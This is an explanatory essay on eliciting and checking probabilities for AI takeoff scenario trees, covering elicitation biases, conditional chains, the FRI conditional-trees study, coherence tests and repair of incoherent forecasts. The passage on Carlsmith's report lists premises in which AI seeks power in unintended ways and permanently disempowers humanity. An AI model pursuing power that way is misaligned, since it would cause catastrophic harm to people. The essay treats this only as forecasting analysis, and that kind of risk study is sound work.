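The institute asked the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that asking what others will say separates a stubborn expert's own view from their forecast of the panel's view. He also objected that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepts that the error doesn't undermine the whole report but considers this question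 one of the report's most important. The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each level of progress, then adding a question that can be scored, such as which answer the panel will choose most often.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error about vote shares, also objected to the choice of branches, arguing that even the lowest option, "slow", described a great deal of progress. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Bouchard thought its probability was less than 1 in 1,000, while some panellists thought AI had already reached it. The institute replied that people were choosing the *best* match, so "slow" also covered anything slower.

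This reply makes the three branches cover every case, but the "slow" branch then includes complete stagnation, so its 28% can't be used as support for the scenario as described. The description also combines abilities that are advancing at different speeds. In it, AI handles about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, a level AI had already passed by February 2026, judging by the Government Office for Science's figure for software tasks. Bouchard's estimate now looks far too low for programming, though the household robots are a separate question. A forecaster could avoid this problem by asking about each ability separately.

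### How the drawing of the branches changes the estimates

Even when branches exclude one another and cover every case, how the forecaster draws them affects the probabilities people give. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram gave the seventh branch 7.8% of failures on average. A second group saw a diagram without three of the named branches, to which the first group had given a total of 39%. The second group should therefore have given "all other problems" about 47%, but they gave it only 14%, and the rest of the omitted branches' share went to the remaining named branches. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what the diagram left out.

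A remainder branch is necessary to cover every case, but forecasters will usually give it too little probability. Before giving it a number, a forecaster should try to list what it contains. For a takeoff tree, this might include a war over Taiwan, a long halt after an accident, or a new technique that makes today's chips much less important. If one of these seems likely enough to affect a decision, it should have its own branch.

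The same experiments found that people gave a cause more total probability when the diagram split it into two branches. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, tested this more generally in five studies that divided the same possibilities differently for different people. They found that estimates lean towards an equal share for every branch. They think people start from equal shares and don't move far enough towards what they believe. The effect was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but it also appeared among experts in decision analysis.

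Suppose a forecaster believes a takeoff of less than a year has a probability of 0.1, but her answers fall halfway between her beliefs and an equal split across the branches. If the only other branch is "a year or more", an equal split gives each branch 0.5, and she answers 0.3. If the tree has five branches, an equal split gives each 0.2, and she answers 0.15. Her estimate has halved, although her beliefs about AI are the same. One way to check for this effect is to ask for the probability twice, using different sets of branches. If the answers differ this much, the forecaster should report the range.

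Another error is to judge a branch more likely because its story is more detailed. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Both events together cannot be more probable than the break alone, but the average estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

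The analysts could not have noticed the contradiction, because each of them saw only one version. But people who see both can still make the mistake. In the best-known experiment from the same article, 142 students read about Linda, a woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller".

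Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 goes into detail because specific hypotheses are useful even when each one is unlikely. He gave the specific goals that AI develops in the scenario perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He also pointed out that a writer who always chooses the most likely next event ends up with too few surprises. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen. Over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A story without any is therefore less likely than not, even though it has the most likely outcome in every month.

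A forecaster can limit the influence of a good story by asking people for probabilities before they read it. They would first see only the event that defines the branch, such as "superintelligence arrives within a year of automated coding", and could read about Chinese robots or the committee's vote afterwards. If the story then raises their estimate, they should be able to name the fact in it that they hadn't considered.

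## Eliciting conditional probabilities along a chain of steps

Once the branches have clear definitions, someone has to supply a probability for each fork, and every fork after the first needs a conditional one. When an outcome requires several steps, the multiplication rule extends to a chain of any length:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps have happened, but people often base their estimates on present conditions instead. Many arguments about multi-step AI forecasts are about whether the forecaster made this mistake.

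### How to ask for a conditional probability

A coherent forecaster gets the same joint probability whatever order the steps come in, but some orders are easier to think through. Chronological order usually works, because people can picture one year and ask what might follow. It also helps to start with any event that would change many later answers. Suppose a chain requires that no war cuts off the supply of chips and that chip production grows enormously. The forecaster gives "no war" a probability of 0.7, and the growth 0.46 without a war and 0.1 with one. Starting with the war, the forecaster multiplies 0.7 by 0.46 to get a joint probability of about 0.32.

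Starting with growth instead of war is harder. The marginal probability of growth is 0.7 × 0.46 (without war) + 0.3 × 0.1 (with war) = 0.35. If production has grown enormously, a war probably didn't stop it, so the probability of "no war" should rise from 0.7 to 0.32 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.91. A forecaster who multiplies 0.35 by 0.7 counts the danger of war twice and gets 0.25 instead of 0.32 for growth without war.

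When estimating each step, the forecaster also has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to illustrate the error he named. In a passage that Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, not the view he would have held after watching Trump succeed at the earlier ones. If the six probabilities had been 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the product would have been about 14%.

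One way to avoid this is to present the earlier steps as dated news. For the three events in the small tree, an interviewer might say: "It is January 2030. AI has replaced the best human AI researchers, and a leading lab's algorithms are improving at five times their 2026 pace. What else has changed?" The forecaster lists the changes, and only then gives a probability that the best downloadable model is within six months of the best closed one. If she had thought the earlier steps unlikely, she should also say what she must have been wrong about, since the same mistake may affect her next answer.

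The interviewer can check the forecaster's answers by asking the question in reverse. In the small tree, A (AI researchers) had a probability of 0.6, B (faster algorithms) had 0.4, and B given A had 0.5. The interviewer asks her to suppose that algorithms are improving at five times the 2026 pace, then asks how likely it is that AI has replaced the best researchers. Her earlier answers imply 0.75, as in the version of the tree with B at the root. If she says 0.6, she has treated A and B as dependent in one direction and independent in the other. The reverse question makes her treat B as evidence about A, when she may have thought of it only as a result of A.

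It is also worth asking what happens if a step fails. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes a forecaster who first gives an event U a probability of 10%, then estimates the probability of a related event O, and of U with and without O. These estimates imply 13% for U. To illustrate with invented numbers, if O has a probability of 0.4, and U has a probability of 0.25 if O happens and 0.05 if it doesn't, then the probability of U is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13. Molly treats the difference between 10% and 13% as useful information, because thinking about O changed the forecaster's mind about U.

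### The conditional trees study

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a method of this kind for the Forecasting Research Institute between May 2022 and October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The interviewees then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. They gave a new probability of extinction assuming the event had happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates.

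The interviewers worked forwards from the earliest date. They think working backwards would have produced different answers but don't know whether these would have been better. They later wished they had also asked how probable each event was. Another problem was that interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events instead of more likely ones.

A team of question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with explicit rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters judged all 75, spending about a minute on each. They then spent about 20 minutes a question on a much smaller set. The aim was to find the questions with the highest "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their probability of the final outcome. If U is the final outcome and C is the event in the question, the value of information is:

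```
VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))
```

D measures how far the new probability p is from the old probability q, and is zero if they are equal. A question therefore scores well only if its answer would change the forecast and the forecaster isn't already sure of that answer. Dividing the result by its maximum, the value of learning U itself, makes it possible to compare forecasters. In the small tree, learning whether A happens has 4.8% of the maximum value for a forecaster who wants to know about B. Someone building a scenario tree can use this measure to decide which questions to make into forks.

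The researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. For events up to 2030, the interview questions had on average nine times the value of information (p = .025, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). For 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

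These ratios somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because most of the 13 questions had already done well in a screening of all 75, while the platform questions were those that had attracted many users. The averages also depend heavily on a few people. The best-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or other basic services. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum score, but one superforecaster's answers gave it 25%, while the other seven people's answers gave it about 0.5% on average. That superforecaster put the probability of the event at 0.5% and thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Without that person's answers, the interview questions' average for 2030 would fall by about a third but still be several times that of the platform questions.

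All eight superforecasters gave extinction a probability of about 1% or less, with an average of 0.25%. Eleven experts who answered some of the same questions averaged 17%. The two groups also valued different information. The experts gave their highest score, 14.7% of the maximum, to a question about whether any AI system would be both highly capable and aligned by 2070, which the superforecasters scored at 0.37%. A tree that suits one group may therefore leave out the forks that matter most to the other.

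The study also shows why forecasters have to consider several steps together. When the superforecasters judged four high-scoring questions separately, they thought on average that a "yes" to each would multiply the risk of extinction by 13, 23, 2.4 and 1.9 respectively. Multiplying these factors would raise the risk about 1,400 times, from 0.25% to far above 100%. When seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers, they thought four "yes" answers would multiply the risk by about 11. A few extreme answers inflate the separate averages, but most of the gap probably exists because the four events are partly signs of the same danger.

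Going through the combinations also seems to have changed some minds. Two of the seven raised their overall probability of extinction about fourfold, although several months had passed since the first survey and news about AI may have influenced them. McCaslin and colleagues caution that nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts are. Their forecasters often began with incoherent answers, and the earliest questions won't resolve until 2030. The value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should.

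### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They wrote for a contest whose judges had given probabilities of about 10% to 45%. They calculated their estimate by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

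| Step | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Software and robots |
| AI learns tasks faster than humans do | 40% | Software and robots |
| Running AI costs less than $25 per hour of human work | 16% | Hardware |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Software and robots |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | Hardware |
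| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Derailments |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | Derailments |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | Derailments |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Derailments |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | Derailments |

The 16% for cost lowers the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than human brains, and that hardware would improve at most about a hundredfold within 15 years. AI would therefore need to do the same work with roughly a thousandth of the computation they attributed to the brain. They gave an 80% chance that the computation AI needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. A bell curve with that spread gives about a 17% chance that AI needs less than a thousandth, close to their 16%.

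They anticipated the objection that any product of ten probabilities will be small, and pointed out that the same method gives transformative AI a 41% probability by 2100. They also told readers who disagreed to change the numbers. If some steps are so closely linked that they either all happen or all fail, a reader should keep the probability of the least likely step and set the others to 100%.

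Applying this advice to the three groups in the table leaves 40% for software and robots, 16% for hardware and 70% for derailments. The product is 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.70 = 0.045, or 4.5%, about eleven times the original estimate. But this correction is valid only if each remaining step would make the others in its group almost certain. If running AI for $25 an hour guaranteed that chip production would expand, the probability of expansion given that cost would be 100%, and the 46% estimate would be a mistake.

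Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did not make that mistake. They had already raised their estimate for chip production on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded, and their unconditional estimate was substantially lower. For war, they started from roughly a 30% chance that China would attack Taiwan and a 10% chance of a global war, then settled on a 40% chance of severe war because they thought AI progress would make one more likely. They gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying AI past the deadline, so the table's figure is 1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 70%. Someone who accepts that these numbers are conditional should multiply all ten and has no reason to prefer 4.5%.

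Some of the numbers are still open to doubt. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that chip production would be easy to expand if AI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. But AI that costs less than $25 an hour probably needs relatively little computation, so 46% may not be right for those futures. They also estimate the probability of war assuming only that the world is "on a trajectory" to transformative AI, while the chain assumes that chip production has already expanded massively, which makes a war that crippled it much less likely. They acknowledge in a footnote that a different order of steps might make more sense here.

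The case for merging the derailments is weaker. Regulation and pandemics have different causes, and avoiding one doesn't guarantee avoiding the other. Keeping all five derailments but merging the software and hardware steps gives 2.4%. If all ten numbers were marginal rather than conditional probabilities, the chance that every step succeeds could be anywhere from 0 to 16%, depending on how the steps were related. The upper limit is 16% because the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely step.

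A chain also gives too low an answer if success at one step can make up for failure at another. More capable AI might get by with cruder robots, and better robots might make up for weaker AI. Suppose the AI and the robots each have an independent 50% chance of being good, and either is enough. The probability of success is then 75%, but a chain that requires both gives 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognised this danger and tried to define steps that any route to transformative AI would have to include. Their step about cost allows better software to make up for worse hardware, but they gave robots a separate step.

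By late 2026 their estimate is mainly of historical interest. The two software steps look much more likely than they did in 2023, given that AI can complete longer software tasks and given Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027. AI also seems to do a good deal of programming for less than $25 for each hour of human work it replaces, which casts doubt on using the brain to estimate how much computation AI needs. Building robots that could do most physical work cheaply remains harder, and chips and power are still scarce.

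Setting the first three steps to 100% and leaving the other seven unchanged raises the result from 0.4% to about 10%. But the other steps should change too, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that transformative AI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of the period. They advised anyone who expected it within five or ten years to lower their estimate of the derailment risk substantially. For example, a 40% chance of severe war over 20 years is about 2.5% a year, or 16% over seven years. If a war still has a 75% chance of causing a long enough delay, the war step rises from 70% to 88%. The regulation step may need a lower probability than in 2023, since a deliberate slowdown is now a serious possibility.

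### Carlsmith's six premises

Long chains also appear in arguments about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave these probabilities, each conditional on the premises before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands how to gain power, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power (65%).
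2. There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such AI without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that has the tendency but still looks attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the AI in use seeks power and causes great harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

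The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product doubles if each of the first five probabilities rises by only about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%. Using low and high estimates for the premises, Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind.

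Carlsmith gave three warnings about his method. People may treat the premises as less closely related than they are, because it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones are true. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the final probability. The conclusion could also be true even if some premises are false, for example if people built dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. For this reason, he considered 5% a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

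The first warning applies especially to premises 3 and 5. If it is very hard to build AI that doesn't seek power, it may also be hard to regain control after something goes wrong. A forecaster who gives premise 5 a probability of 40% should be picturing a world in which the usual safety methods have failed and AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictures today's world, in which engineers fix most faults quickly, will give too low a number.

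To test the effect of having many premises, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These again multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Giving the short version to one group of forecasters and the long version to another would be more informative.

His first premise looks nearly settled in late 2026, because AI systems plan and carry out long tasks and outperform experts in some areas of research. Setting it to 100% and leaving the others alone raises the total from 5% to about 8%. But as with the ten-step chain, it would be better to reconsider the other premises too, now that people can study such systems directly.

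### When a chain misleads

Arbital's *Multiple Stage Fallacy* explains how reluctance to give high probabilities can make the estimate for a whole chain far too low. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Without the market price, 90% might have sounded overconfident, and people who know the research on overconfidence may be especially reluctant to say it. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any step can't give a ten-step chain more than 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each step actually has a 95% probability given the earlier ones, the chain's probability is about 60%.

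Nate Soares of MIRI, commenting on Carlsmith's report, thought its 5% estimate was much too low. He argued that the chain should list the steps to a good outcome instead of a disaster, because the good outcome is the one that needs many things to go right. Suppose survival requires five successes, such as solving the technical problem and persuading every leading company to use the solution, and a forecaster gives each an 80% probability, conditional on the ones before it. The probability of survival is then 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the probability of disaster is 67%. A forecaster who cautiously avoids high numbers will therefore tend to find disaster unlikely using Carlsmith's chain and likely using this one.

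Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95%, which matches his original 5% estimate for catastrophe. But he kept the same six premises and reversed each one, so catastrophe still required all six original premises to hold. The restatement checks whether the wording affected his estimate. It can't show whether survival also depends on conditions that his premises leave out.

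The multiplication rule is a theorem, so the errors come from the numbers people put into it or from steps that the outcome doesn't need. Carlsmith adds that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook them. Evidence that chains can be biased doesn't show that another method is better. Silver's failed forecast is only one case, so it can't establish how often forecasters who use chains do worse than those who don't.

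Listing many ways an outcome could happen can cause the opposite error, overestimating its probability, as *Disjunctive Arguments Can Be a Reverse Multiple-Stage Fallacy* points out. Suppose a disaster could happen through ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a true probability of 1%, for a total of 10%. A forecaster who considers each route separately and gives it 4%, which may still seem cautious, ends up with 40%.

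A forecaster can look for both errors by building one chain for an outcome and a separate chain, with different steps, for its opposite. Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 33% for survival add up to only 38%. If the two outcomes cover every case, at least one of the chains must be leaving out routes to its outcome or giving some steps too little probability.

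## Testing the estimates for incoherence and correcting them

Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 33% for survival are incoherent together because they don't sum to 1. Other conflicts are harder to notice, so a forecaster should run a few tests before publishing a tree.

### Five tests

It makes sense to run them in this order, since the early ones are quick and a mistake there would spoil the later ones:

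```
1. Branches of a fork:   P(branch 1) + P(branch 2) + ... = 1
2. Deadlines:            P(by 2028) ≤ P(by 2030)
3. Joint probability:    max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))
4. Weighted average:     P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)
5. Bayes' rule:          P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A) / P(B)
```

The deadline test applies whenever one event guarantees another. AI that speeds up research tenfold has also sped it up threefold, so the tenfold speed-up can't be more probable than the threefold one. Lifland's forecast passes because he gives 30% to under a year and 60% to under three years. A failure is easy to miss when different experts give estimates for different dates.

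The small tree also illustrates the joint probability test. A (AI researchers) has a probability of 0.6, and B (faster algorithms) has 0.4. A and B can't happen together more often than B happens, so their joint probability is at most 0.4. P(B|A) is the joint probability divided by P(A), so it can't exceed 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.667. A forecaster who answers 0.75 for P(B|A) implies a joint probability of 0.45, which is more than the 0.4 she gave B.

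The lower bound matters when the two events' probabilities sum to more than 1. C (a downloadable model close behind the best closed one) has a probability of 0.5 and A has a probability of 0.6, which sum to 1.1. A and C must therefore overlap by at least 0.1, and P(C|A) must be between 0.167 and 0.833.

A failed test doesn't show which number is wrong. The forecaster who said 0.75 may have been right about that and too low on B. Suppose she lowers the 0.75 to 0.6, which is within the bounds, and keeps 0.25 for B if A doesn't happen. She now fails the weighted-average test, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.46, and her estimate for B is 0.4. A rough version of this test, which needs no multiplication, is to check that the marginal lies between the two conditionals.

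Bayes' rule expresses the interviewer's reverse question as a formula. The original tree passes this test, since 0.6 × 0.5 and 0.4 × 0.75 both equal 0.30.

Answers can pass the test for every pair of events and still be incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives A and B a joint probability of 0.05, A and C 0.15, and B and C 0.05. Each joint probability is within its bounds. But the probability that at least one of the three events happens is the sum of the marginals, minus the three joint probabilities, plus the probability that all three happen. That is at least 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, which is impossible. The answers are coherent if and only if the eight paths can be given non-negative probabilities that sum to 1 and reproduce every answer. A computer can check this easily, even for a tree of ten yes-or-no questions.

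People round their estimates, so small failures of coherence are normal. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure a failure by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a market where prices move with each trade. If an event and its opposite have probabilities x and y, the profit is −2 log(√(x(1 − y)) + √(y(1 − x))). For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, the smallest failure they count. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but the profit is 0.057, nearly six times as large. By this measure, probabilities near 0 and 1 need the most checking, and the most alarming branches of a takeoff tree often have probabilities in those ranges.

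### Testing a survey of economists

One survey provides enough data to try the weighted-average test on real forecasts. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic growth, employment and other outcomes, overall and under each scenario.

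The new question covers the same scenarios that the LEAP panel had judged, but the economists gave the probability that each scenario will be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030, rather than its vote share. Their average answers were 38.6% for slow, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid, which sum to 100%.

The rule that conditionals average to the marginal also holds for the mean of a quantity, such as growth. Here are the economists' forecasts of yearly growth in the five years to the beginning of 2050:

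| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median growth forecast | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.386 | 2.0% | 0.77 |
| Moderate | 0.474 | 2.8% | 1.33 |
| Rapid | 0.140 | 3.5% | 0.49 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 2.59% |

The economists' overall forecast was 2.5%, about 0.1 points lower. For the five years to 2030, the scenario forecasts were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Their weighted average is 2.47%, and the overall forecast was again 2.5%.

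A gap this small isn't evidence of incoherence, because these forecasts are medians, and an overall median need not equal the weighted average of the conditional medians. Suppose an economist expects exactly 10% growth with rapid progress and exactly 2% without it, and gives rapid progress a probability of 0.14. Her mean forecast is 0.14 × 10 + 0.86 × 2 = 3.1%, but her median is 2%, because she gives 2% growth a probability of 0.86.

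The published figures are also medians across economists, and the middle economist on one question may not be the middle one on the next. The medians can therefore be incoherent even when every economist is coherent. For example, three economists might think two scenarios equally likely and forecast growth of 1%, 2% and 3% in one scenario, and 5%, 2% and 3% in the other. If each economist's overall forecast is the average of their two scenario forecasts, the overall forecasts are 3%, 2% and 3%. The group's medians are then 2% and 3% for the scenarios and 3% overall, although the average of 2% and 3% is 2.5%. Individual errors may also cancel out, so the close match in the survey doesn't show that each economist was coherent.

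Karger and colleagues therefore also ran seven automatic checks on individual answers. Some looked for contradictions, such as unemployment and employment shares that added up to more than 100%. Others looked for typing errors or unusual opinions, such as growth above 30% a year, or an effect of AI opposite to the direction that more than 85% of respondents expected.

The check closest to the weighted-average test was very lenient. As published, it flagged an overall forecast only if the gap between that forecast and the weighted average was more than five times the forecast itself. An economist who forecast 2.5% growth overall would pass even if the weighted average of her scenario forecasts was 15%. A forecast that 61% of adults would be in the labour force could never fail, because the gap would have to exceed 305 percentage points.

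A stricter check required the overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. If the scenarios cover every case, this must hold for medians as well as means.

The researchers emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers they had flagged, explained each problem and invited them to revise. Nobody had to change an answer that reflected a real belief, and people who spent a long time on the review could receive an extra $50. The researchers then discarded a person's forecasts for an outcome only if the overall forecast was still outside the range of the scenario forecasts.

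The aggregate forecasts hardly changed. The economists' forecast of growth to 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, while their overall forecasts stayed at 2.5% for both periods. The AI experts' forecast of labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress fell from 55% to 54%. But a few strange answers have little effect on a median, so stable medians don't mean that errors were rare. In the growth results, 64 of the 69 economists remained, but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, who had no chance to revise their answers.

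Asking for forecasts under each scenario also helps show where forecasters disagree. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected growth of 2.6% a year to 2030, and the others expected 2.2%. Assuming rapid progress, the first group forecast 3.3% and the second 3.5%. Forecasts varied much more within each group than between the two, and Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Anyone adding economic outcomes to a takeoff tree should therefore spend more time on the probabilities of those outcomes given each rate of AI progress than on the probabilities of the rates themselves.

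### Least-squares repair

It is best for the forecaster to revise the estimates herself, since she may remember why she gave each number. If she isn't available, or can't decide which number to change, an analyst can replace her estimates with the nearest coherent set. Least-squares repair chooses the coherent set that minimizes the sum of the squared changes.

If the estimates for the branches of one fork sum to more than 1, correcting them usually means subtracting the same amount from each. For example, estimates of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.25 sum to 1.20. Subtracting a third of the extra 0.20, or about 0.067, from each gives 0.383, 0.433 and 0.183.

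The repaired estimates get a better squared-error score than the originals whichever branch occurs. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each estimate and its result, which is 1 for the branch that occurs and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. The last column of the table shows a simpler repair, rescaling, which divides each estimate by the total of 1.20 to give 0.375, 0.417 and 0.208.

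| Branch that occurs | Original | Least squares | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| Second | 0.515 | 0.502 | 0.524 |
| Third | 1.015 | 1.002 | 0.941 |

Least squares improves the score by 0.013 in every row. This is 3 × 0.067², the squared distance between the old and new estimates. If we plot each set of three estimates as a point in space, the coherent sets lie on a flat surface, and least squares moves the original point onto it at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, this reduces the point's squared distance to every possible outcome by the same amount.

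De Finetti proved that, under squared error, every incoherent set of probabilities can be replaced by a coherent set with a better total score in every possible outcome, and that no coherent set can be improved on in this way. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) extends this result to every continuous "proper" score, meaning one under which people expect the best result by stating exactly what they believe. With squared error, someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. If the penalty is the absolute error, they expect 0.48 for saying 0.6 and 0.47 for saying 0.65, so exaggerating lowers the expected penalty and the score isn't proper.

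This argument for coherence is better than the one about bookmakers because it applies to forecasters who never bet. But the guaranteed gain in the example is small. The repaired estimates score 0.502 if the second branch occurs and 1.002 if the third does, so the accuracy of the forecast affects the score far more than the repair does.

Rescaling has no such guarantee for squared error, and here it makes the score worse if the second branch occurs, because it lowers that branch's estimate, the largest, by the most. Other measures are also reasonable. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) compares squared distance with a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratios between old and new probabilities. By that measure, rescaling gives the nearest coherent set for the branches of a fork. Rescaling also always improves a different proper score, the sum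 of the estimates minus the natural logarithm of the estimate for the branch that occurs. In this example the gain is 0.018.

The choice between least squares and rescaling matters most for improbable branches. Suppose the estimates are 0.70, 0.45 and 0.05, which again sum to 1.20. Subtracting 0.067 from each would make the last one negative, so least squares sets it to 0 and the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. If the third branch is a catastrophe, least squares has given that catastrophe a probability of 0, whereas rescaling would give it 0.042. Rescaling is usually the safer choice for a takeoff tree with rare but serious branches.

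Repairing conditional probabilities can also have odd results. The forecaster who gave A 0.6, B 0.4 and B given A 0.75 implied a joint probability of 0.45. If the analyst applies least squares to A, B and the joint probability, A stays at 0.6, while B and the joint probability both become 0.425. These numbers are coherent, but they imply that B can never happen without A, which she didn't say and may not believe. An analyst should read the whole repaired tree before using it, and look for paths whose probability has fallen to zero.

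### Combining several people's estimates

Averaging can turn coherent estimates into an incoherent set. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with three judges who each answer only two of three questions:

| | First event | Second event | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.75 | 0.20 | no answer |
| Bob | 0.60 | no answer | 0.40 |
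| Chris | no answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Each judge's answers are coherent, but the average probability for both events together is twice the average for the second event. Least squares can correct this by finding the coherent probabilities closest to all six answers. The first event stays at 0.675, while the second event and both events together each get 0.15. The same incoherence can arise in a takeoff tree when a chip specialist and an AI researcher answer different questions.

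With many judges and events, this calculation soon becomes too large to do all at once. Predd and Kulkarni therefore correct one small group of related estimates at a time and cycle through the groups repeatedly. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* develops a method of this kind for experts who skip questions, and reports that its accuracy compares well with rival methods.

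Analysts can also give less weight to incoherent judges, as Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009) argue in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*. Suppose one forecaster gives three branches probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and another gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.25, which are incoherent because they sum to 1.20. After least-squares repair, the plain average for the first branch is 0.342. Giving the coherent forecaster three times the weight lowers it to 0.321.

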